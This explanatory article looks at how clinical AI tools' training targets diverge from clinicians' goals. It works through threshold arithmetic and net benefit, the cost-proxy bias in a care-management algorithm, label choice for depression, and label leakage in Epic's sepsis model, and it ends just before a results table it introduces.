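# Matching what clinicians want with what a decision-support AI optimises, and how repeated trials revise both

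## How a tool's objective and a clinician's objective can differ

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while the clinician is making a decision. Older tools follow rules written by people, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders a drug that reacts with one the patient already takes. Newer tools use machine learning to find patterns in many past patients' records that came before an event such as a heart attack, then estimate the chance of the same event for a patient now on the ward. Other tools analyse scans, and those that use large language models write their advice in sentences. In a 2024 survey, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI inside their electronic health records, the software that holds patients' charts.

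Developers must give a decision-support tool something measurable to optimise, such as a diagnosis code to predict or a reviewer's score to raise. The clinician wants a better decision for a particular patient at a particular moment, which no database records. The two often improve together, which is why the approach can work. When they don't, a tool can keep improving on its own measure without helping anyone, and people usually discover this only by trying the tool, looking at what went wrong and changing something.

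### From the record to the patient

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide to AI for clinicians, opens with a nurse whose pager goes off at 2 AM. An algorithm has flagged a patient for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The patient has no fever and looks well, and the algorithm has already produced three sepsis alerts this shift. Someone has a few seconds to decide whether to believe the alert.

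Several steps lead to that page. The hospital's records hold vital signs, laboratory results, orders and notes. The developers choose one recorded variable, called the target or label, for the model to learn to predict. The records contain only indirect evidence of sepsis, such as a billing code or an order for antibiotics. Training adjusts the model until its outputs for past patients match the target as closely as possible. The model then turns a new patient's current data into a score, often a probability. When the score crosses a threshold set by the hospital or the vendor, the software alerts someone. That person examines the patient, draws blood, starts antibiotics or dismisses the alert, and the patient gets better or worse only after that.

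The training objective covers only the early part of this chain. It does not measure whether the page comes in time, whether the nurse believes it or whether the treatment helps. For this reason Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that developers should start from the outcome they hope to improve, ask what clinicians would have to do differently to improve it, and only then choose what to predict. On this view, a clinical AI tool's worth, like a drug's, is the difference that using it makes to patients.

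### Where the two come apart

A tool's objective can differ from a clinician's because of the target, the outcome its developer chooses for it to predict. As Abdelqader and colleagues point out, a developer can define sepsis by billing codes, surveillance definitions, what clinicians wrote or how they treated the patient, and each choice yields a different model. A model trained on treatment patterns learns in part to predict what doctors already suspect, which is of little use to a doctor who wants a warning before they suspect it. Sometimes the target is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what matters, as when US health systems used predicted cost to find the patients in greatest need of care.

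A prediction can also be correct but badly timed. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and getting an alert about the patient's resuscitation status, which they had not opened the chart to update.

A tool's objective and a clinician's can also differ in how the output should be used. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted nurses to order a suicide-assessment consultation. It was triggered by a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's running problem list, whatever the reason for admission, and the alert itself offered no action. Joshi and colleagues give a subtler case. Doctors diagnose structural heart disease with an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan,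 but AI models may be able to detect it from an electrocardiogram, which is twenty times cheaper and ten times more common. A hospital can run such a model only on patients already due for an echocardiogram, to spare some of them the scan, or on everyone who has an electrocardiogram, to find disease that nobody had suspected. These are different goals, and accuracy figures from patients who had both tests do not apply to the wider group, because the disease is not equally common there.

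The goal also depends on whom one asks. A hospital may want shorter stays, a payer may want lower bills, and a patient may want above all to avoid a painful procedure. Abdelqader and colleagues warn that a tool can improve a metric administrators value while making frontline staff's work worse, or move work from physicians to nurses without anyone acknowledging it.

AI researchers call the general form of this problem alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend when they can specify it only incompletely. *Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (2024) treats alignment as partly technical, a matter of making the system behave as intended, and partly normative, a matter of choosing whose values it should follow. Clinical tools pose both problems in a small and fairly measurable form, and even a formula with no aims of its own can pose them if it predicts the wrong variable.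 *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal for assuring healthcare AI, adds that clinicians, regulators and users can contest a value only once someone has spelled it out. For example, an alert threshold sets how many needless interventions a hospital will accept for each useful one, and a nurse who disagrees with that ratio can't contest it until someone states it.

### When a risk is high enough to act on

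The ratio follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a patient has the condition with probability r. Acting on a patient who has it brings a benefit B, and acting on one who does not have it does harm H. On average, acting gains r × B and costs (1 − r) × H. The gain exceeds the cost when

r > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, p. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* works through an example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so p = 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Clinicians apply such thresholds intuitively. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy.

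Pauker and Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. A later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived separate thresholds for ordering a test and for treating without one. Likewise, a sepsis alarm that leads to a second look at the patient can fire at a low risk because a false alarm does little harm, while one that leads straight to antibiotics should fire only at a higher risk.

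The same p gives a way to grade a whole tool. Net benefit, in the form that *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives, is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where n is the number of patients, TP the number of true positives (flagged patients who have the condition) and FP the number of false positives (flagged patients who do not). The weight p/(1 − p) equals H/B, so it converts false alarms into the same currency as correct ones. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a wine importer's profit, with p setting the exchange rate between what comes in and what goes out. A net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 sick patients in every 100 with no false alarms at all.

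Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. A tool flags 200 patients, and 40 of them have it. One doctor would act at a risk of 10%, and so would accept up to nine false alarms for each real case. The tool's net benefit for this doctor is 0.04 − 0.16 × 1/9, or about 0.022, which is equivalent to finding 22 cases with no false alarms. A colleague would act only at a risk of 20%, and so would accept up to four false alarms for each real case. The net benefit is then 0.04 − 0.16 × 1/4, which is zero, so the colleague would do as well without the tool.

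| Risk at which the clinician would act (p) | Net benefit of acting on the 200 flagged | Net benefit of acting on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.022 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 0.000 | −0.188 |
| 30% | −0.029 | −0.357 |

Acting on nobody always scores zero, so a tool has to beat both zero and the right-hand column. Here it does so for any p between 1.25% and 20%. These limits are the risks of sepsis in the two groups, 1.25% among patients without a flag (10 of 800) and 20% among those with one. A clinician who would act on a risk below 1.25% would score higher by treating everybody, and one who needs a risk above 20% would score higher by treating nobody.

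The two doctors can agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether to keep it. Changing the alert threshold doesn't settle the disagreement, because any single setting for the whole ward has to favour one of them. If a higher setting flags only 80 patients, of whom 25 have sepsis, the colleague's net benefit rises from zero to about 0.011, but the first doctor's falls from 0.022 to 0.019.

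Real clinicians differ by more than this. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced reasonable thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, three for every two. Patients' preferences also vary. In the prostate-biopsy example that Vickers and colleagues use, a man with school-age children may want any lethal cancer found early, while another man with the same risk dislikes invasive procedures and would rather wait.

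### What accuracy scores leave out

Developers more often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because it measures only ranking, it doesn't reflect how much people mind each kind of error, and Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC value is high enough to make a model "useful". It also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the probabilities are right. If every risk estimate were divided by ten, an example from Vickers and colleagues, the AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would be told his risk was 4% and go home without a biopsy.

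Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is closer to what the person holding the pager experiences. It is 20% in the ward above, but it depends heavily on how common the condition is. It would drop to about 5% in a ward where 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, even if the tool caught the same share of the sick and wrongly flagged the same share of the well.

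ADNEX shows that a model can score well yet add only a small gain. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUROC was 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43, because malignancy was so common and the threshold so low. Compared with operating on everyone, the model adds the equivalent of about 1.4 correctly treated women per 100. This gain may well be worth having, but the AUROC does not show how large it is.

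### Alert fatigue and overrides

Net benefit counts every flag as if the clinician acted on it, but in practice clinicians start to ignore alerts after too many unhelpful ones, a tendency called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians override some medication alerts more than 90% of the time. Overriding becomes a habit, so each false alarm makes clinicians less likely to respond to the next true one. A low threshold, which produces more false alarms, therefore does more harm than net benefit accounts for.

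An override (a decision not to follow the tool's advice) is poor evidence of fatigue by itself. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that it may equally reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports why clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. In 283 cases they said they would repeat the measurement, in 188 that they would review the chart and in 179 that they would talk to the patient. Some added that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. At least by their own account, most of these clinicians had not dismissed the problem but wanted a different next step from the one on the screen, which is useful for a developer to know.

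### What a trial can change

A hospital that is unhappy with its sepsis alarm can revise the model's objective, the alarm's threshold and interface, or the users' own practice or goal. Developers can retrain the model on a stricter definition of sepsis. Without changing the model, the hospital can raise the score that triggers an alert or put the order for a blood test inside the alert. It can also require staff to answer every page within ten minutes, or decide that the alarm exists to prompt a second look and not to start treatment. Any of these changes can lower the override rate, so a lower rate does not show whether the alerts became more accurate, the software made them harder to dismiss, or managers told nurses to accept them.

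How much a trial reveals depends on who sees the output. In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the tool runs on live patients but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. Joshi and colleagues cite a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants that did worse in its silent run than in development, because the children's ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys and the image formats had all shifted. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a team in Britain's National Health Service first ran its system in shadow mode and used the findings to choose its settings. Silent runs are cheap and safe, but many of them measure little. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples, most of which reported AUROC and similar figures, while far fewer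 checked the outputs against what was clinically true of the patients. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that even a careful silent run cannot directly establish whether a tool saves time or changes decisions.

In a pilot, a small number of clinicians use the tool while researchers observe them. Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *It depends*, took three successive versions of a chest X-ray tool to 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya. They concluded that the tool's function, medical focus, decision threshold and explanations all had to fit the particular clinic and user. They also caution that people build assumptions about the place of use into the model when they choose and label the training data, which leaves less to adjust once the tool arrives. Pilots are good for finding badly timed alerts, but they are usually too small to show whether patients do better.

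A randomised trial randomly assigns the tool to patients, clinicians or wards, and then compares results. Abdelqader and colleagues describe one in which doctors who had access to a large language model reasoned no better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone did better than both groups. A silent run would have looked like a success because it would have measured only the model's performance.

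*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out these tests in the usual order, from old data through a silent run and early clinical use to a randomised trial, followed by continued surveillance. Surveillance is necessary partly because, as Joshi and colleagues note, putting a tool into use can change how well it works. If a sepsis alarm prompts early antibiotics that work, some of its correct warnings will look like false alarms in the records. Retraining on those records will then teach the model to give low scores to patients like those it helped.

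## Predicting cost when the goal was to find the sickest patients

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment, so that someone with diabetes and heart failure, for example, is less likely to end up in an emergency room. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

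Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the largest such algorithms. They had access to its inputs, predictions and training target, which outsiders rarely see. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They did not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum.

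### From benefit to need to cost

A health system running such a programme wants to know which patients would benefit most from a place. No record shows how much better a patient would do with the extra help than without it, because each patient either gets the help or doesn't. Health systems therefore assume, as Obermeyer and colleagues explain, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The task then becomes predicting future health needs, but no database records those either, so the developer used total medical spending over the following year instead.

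Cost was a reasonable thing to predict because insurance claims record spending precisely, sick people usually cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

The tool uses a year of a patient's claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict their total cost the next year. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme. Primary-care doctors of patients above the 55th percentile received information from the patients' records and a request to consider enrolling them.

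Spending depends on the care people get as well as on how ill they are. Two 55-year-olds could have the same diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney damage. One has a salaried job, lives near a clinic, sees a kidney specialist every three months and has $10,000 in claims. The other is an hourly worker who lives two bus rides from the clinic, keeps one appointment, never sees the specialist and has $8,000 in claims, much of it from a single night in the emergency room. A model trained on many such records will predict a smaller bill for someone with the second patient's history, and will usually be right. If the cutoff is a predicted $10,000, only the first patient gets the nurse. If spending rises in proportion to illness, the second would have to be a quarter sicker to get the same score.

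Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because the claims data still include the missed appointments and the lower spending that follows from them.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered primary-care patients in the hospital's risk-based insurance contracts from 2013 to 2015, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each patient's score with what happened in the year it was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

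A count of conditions depends on doctors having diagnosed them, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at measurements. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%.

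The tool looked fair when judged on cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. A developer who checked calibration separately for each group would have found little wrong.

Average spending would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients in the sample cost more per year than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Only when the researchers compared people with the same number of conditions did they find that Black patients cost less, by $1,801. These patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. The researchers point to transport, inflexible jobs, child care, and how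 doctors and Black patients interact. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

To see how much this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation sorts people by the illnesses they turned out to have, which no tool can know in advance, so the result isn't a forecast of what a better tool would achieve.

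Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reported that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many data elements other than cost to select patients. On this view, the score is only a starting point that doctors can correct. The hospital's enrolment records can be used to test this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Doctors could not choose freely, because eligibility also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended. Even so, at this hospital the other information did little to change who was enrolled.

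### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows what share of all costs and conditions belonged to the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

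| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, as expected, and none does terribly on the others. A developer could defend any of them by the usual standards of accuracy. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

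Total cost was a poor fit for the payer's goal as well as the clinician's. The programmes save money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that aimed only to save money should therefore prioritise patients with high avoidable costs. The table shows that the avoidable-cost model captures more avoidable cost than the total-cost model, and more illness too. The model trained on chronic conditions captures almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model.

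After this analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, whose staff repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training procedure but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

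That is a large effect for a change to one variable. But both figures come from past records, so they show which patients would have ranked higher, not an improvement in anyone's health. The measure used to evaluate the model was also closely related to the new target. A model trained partly to predict health will tend to score better on a count of chronic conditions, whether or not it has improved in other ways. A harder test would use a measure of illness that the index left out.

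### What became of the tool

The study drew a quick official response. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, telling it to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it (Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). Two senators asked two federal agencies and five of the largest health companies what they were doing about bias in such tools (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*).

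More than four years later, at a hearing in February 2024, published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, Obermeyer said that he had worked unpaid with the company's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm. But it was "not totally clear" to him whether the company was selling the rebuilt version or the original. He added that none of the companies with cost-predicting tools had publicly disavowed them. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". At the hearing he described this as a belief, based on having seen no evidence of their withdrawal, so it doesn't establish how many hospitals still use them.

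His testimony also explains why a hospital might not notice that a tool predicts cost. He wrote that many developers describe cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". A buyer who hears that a tool predicts risk has no reason to ask what it was trained on.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on work with dozens of health organisations. It distinguishes a tool's ideal target, what it should predict, from its actual target, the variable it does predict. Some biased tools have the right target but miss it for certain groups. Pulse oximeters, for instance, aim to measure blood oxygen but do so less accurately in Black patients. The playbook reports that a wrong target was far more common in its work with these organisations. Besides cost, its examples include a standard emergency triage index that depends partly on the resources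 a nurse expects a patient to use, which vary with race and insurance, and a knee X-ray score based on what radiologists see, although they miss some causes of knee pain. Routine accuracy checks cannot catch a wrong target, because they compare the predictions with the actual target.

### Whose account of depression

Cost and diagnosis data come from different departments, but in psychiatry the diagnosis itself can be in dispute. The doctor and the patient can disagree about whether the patient is ill, and no blood test can settle it. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) examines what happens to a model when developers choose the doctor's diagnosis or the patient's own account to define the illness. It cites a review of 19 studies that used machine learning on health records to predict or diagnose depression, only one of which defined depression by patients' own reports.

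The data came from 644,387 adults treated at US community health centres between 2012 and 2019. Diagnosis codes represented the doctor's view, and the PHQ-9, a nine-question form about the past two weeks that gives a score from 0 to 27, represented the patient's. Patients counted as depressed on the PHQ-9 only if they scored 26 or 27, because tiredness or poor sleep from a physical illness can raise lower scores. A combined target required both the code and the score. Only 44.5% of patients with scores this high had a diagnosis of depression in their records.

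Tonge and Adams trained a decision tree, a model that sorts patients using a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict each target. They used 70% of the patients for training and the rest for testing.

| Target | Patients who meet it | AUROC | Share of those patients flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's diagnosis code | 19% | 0.63 | 33% | 37% |
| Patient's score of 26 or 27 | 1.3% | 0.62 | 28% | 3% |
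| Both | about 0.6% | 0.63 | 30% | 1% |

All three models were almost equally weak. On the test patients, the AUROC for the doctor-based target was only 0.01 higher than for the patient-based target, well within the margin of error, although the abstract reports higher AUROC values for the doctor-based target. A developer choosing by AUROC would have had no real reason to prefer any of the three. The large differences in positive predictive value mostly reflect how rare the stricter targets are.

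The models relied on different information. With the doctor's code as the target, the five most influential inputs were an anxiety diagnosis, being White, being unmarried, smoking and being female. With the patient's score, race was no longer in the top five, which were younger age, an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried and the two blood pressure readings. One explanation is that doctors record depression less readily in Black patients, as several studies cited by Tonge and Adams have found, and that the model trained on the doctor's code learned this pattern. The experiment can't establish this, because its targets differ in severity as well as in source. The code covers any recorded depression, including mild cases, while the score picks out only the most extreme. When the researchers lowered the score's cutoff to 20, the patient-based model found 49% of the patients who met it, but they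 reported the influential inputs only for the original three models.

Each target suits a different use. A model trained on diagnosis codes, like a sepsis model trained on treatment patterns, mostly finds what doctors already suspect, which might help a clinic complete its records. The questionnaire can identify some of the patients doctors overlook. But it covers only two weeks, so someone whose treatment is working may score low and still have the illness. Requiring both a diagnosis and a high score means that two sources agree on every case, but it counts as healthy the 55.5% of extreme scorers with no diagnosis, the people a screening tool most needs to find.

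### If every target is a proxy

Chronic conditions and questionnaires are proxies too, as Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues concede. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and a clinic can measure blood pressure only in people who come in. If Black patients with less access to care also have more undiagnosed illness, the count of conditions understates their need, and the true gap at equal scores was probably wider than 4.8 conditions to 3.8.

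Some proxies are worse than others, and the size of a proxy's errors matters less than whose records contain them. If a blood pressure cuff reads a little high or low at random, a model trained on its readings becomes somewhat less accurate for everyone. Spending understates how sick people are when they struggle to get care, so a model trained on it moves help away from them. More data will not fix that, because the model will only get better at predicting their lower spending.

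A good target also has to fit the decision. In emergency triage, where a false alarm does little harm, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. When the team used that list as the target, they found that the existing triage index caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. Care management is different because places are limited, so giving one to somebody who doesn't need it takes it away from another patient.

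Since no single measure is free of bias, the researchers recommend checking a tool against several. The case against the cost target is strong because the count of conditions, blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia all pointed the same way, and a laboratory value does not depend on a doctor's opinion as a diagnosis does. But all these measures exist only for people who came in. One organisation that worked with the researchers found a way around this for diabetes. The usual method trains a model on all patients and in effect treats anyone without an HbA1c result as healthy. The organisation instead trained its model only on patients who had taken the test, used it to estimate the risk of those who had not, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients at highest risk. Early results suggested that these were disproportionately patients of colour and people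 in poorer neighbourhoods. Results from the kits can show whether the model was right about patients who had no HbA1c result in the original records.

The programme's first assumption is that the sickest patients gain the most from extra help, and even a perfect measure of need would not test it. Someone with advanced heart failure may get little from a nurse's phone calls, while a less sick patient with badly controlled blood pressure may avoid a stroke because of them. Neither the new index nor a count of chronic conditions measures how much each patient would benefit. To find out, a health system would have to offer places at random to patients with a range of scores and compare their outcomes.

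## A hospital sepsis alarm and its second version

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used electronic health record software from Epic Systems. The software comes with a sepsis alarm, built on a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals turned on the first version, the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic released a second version in 2022, and researchers at four health systems have since run both on the same patients.

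### A target that followed the doctors

Epic built version 1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. To set the weights, Epic needed past sepsis cases and a start time for each. It identified the cases from billing codes and used the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, as the start, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

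Both choices depend on a clinician having noticed the sepsis. If nobody does, the record contains no billing code and no intervention, and the model is trained as if the patient had been healthy. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who later tested the model, said that Epic had essentially trained it to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

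A model with this target can score well without warning anyone. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 2 pm, suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics, blood cultures and a test for lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score jumps at 2:15. At 3 pm the laboratory reports that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher checking the records later will see a high score 45 minutes before sepsis began and count it as a correct early warning, but the doctor received an alert about a patient they were already treating. Another patient on the same ward has the same infection, but nobody suspects it, so nobody orders the drugs or tests and the score stays low.

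Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has got into the inputs. Here it is the clinicians' own suspicion that leaks.

### Testing version 1

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Patients counted as having sepsis if they met the federal surveillance criteria, or if they had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases.

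Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients whose sepsis the alert caught, so most of those cases didn't need an alarm. The alert could have sped up treatment for the other 183, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach each one.

Singh said the two sides differed over what sepsis was and when it started; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that supports him. The study defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, as good as Epic's own figures.

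*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one, and that each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user. It also said that in real use the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

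Epic was right that different users need different thresholds. But the threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, and a higher one would have made the model miss even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. In another study of version 1, quoted by EHRIntelligence, higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many patients and made late alerts even later. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, the same study concluded that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis and acted". If the score rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics, changing the threshold can't make the alert come before the order.

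Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such orders. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score the patient reached before a cutoff time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cutoffs. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which they took as a sign that a clinician was treating or investigating possible sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

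| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figure of 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it does not measure how well the model predicts sepsis. The figure of 0.62 is close to the 2021 result. Before clinicians had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

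Some of the fall could reflect having less data in the record earlier on. The median septic patient had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Version 1's fell further, by 0.15 compared with 0.09, which suggests that it did depend on the orders. But the comparison model was also barely better than chance, so removing clinicians' orders from the inputs is not enough alone to produce an early warning. For some patients, the record may contain little sign of sepsis until a doctor at the bedside suspects it.

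The earliest cutoff is also a harsh test. Doctors order lactate tests and fluids for reasons other than suspected sepsis. Also, if an alert led a hesitant doctor to move from a blood test to antibiotics, it would be useful, but this analysis would exclude it.

Evidence on patient outcomes is limited and mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used version 1. Dutta and colleagues cite another in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced an alert that used the model. That study compared patients before and after the alert was introduced, and identified sepsis cases from billing codes. If the alert and the campaign around it led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even if no extra patients survived.

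### What Epic changed

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on version 2 in February 2021 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). This was four months before the Michigan validation came out, so the criticism may have shaped the revision but can't have started it.

The company changed three things. First, it replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic said this definition had not existed when it developed version 1. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to records, they usually count a patient as having sepsis if a clinician has taken a culture and given antibiotics within a set period, and a standard score of organ function has worsened by at least two points around the same time.

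Second, Epic replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees. This method builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. It can learn, for example, that a fast heartbeat matters more when the patient's blood pressure is also low. Third, hospitals can retrain the model on their own past patients, whereas version 1 used the same weights at every hospital.

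The new target is closer to what a clinician means by sepsis, because it requires organ failure and not just a billing code. But it still requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treats counts as not having it, and an alert about that patient counts as a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues also list medication administration and procedures among version 2's inputs, so the model still has some information about what clinicians are doing.

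### Four health systems, one model

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, just after each had switched to it. Each had retrained the model on its own patients. Version 1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two. The table gives version 2's results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

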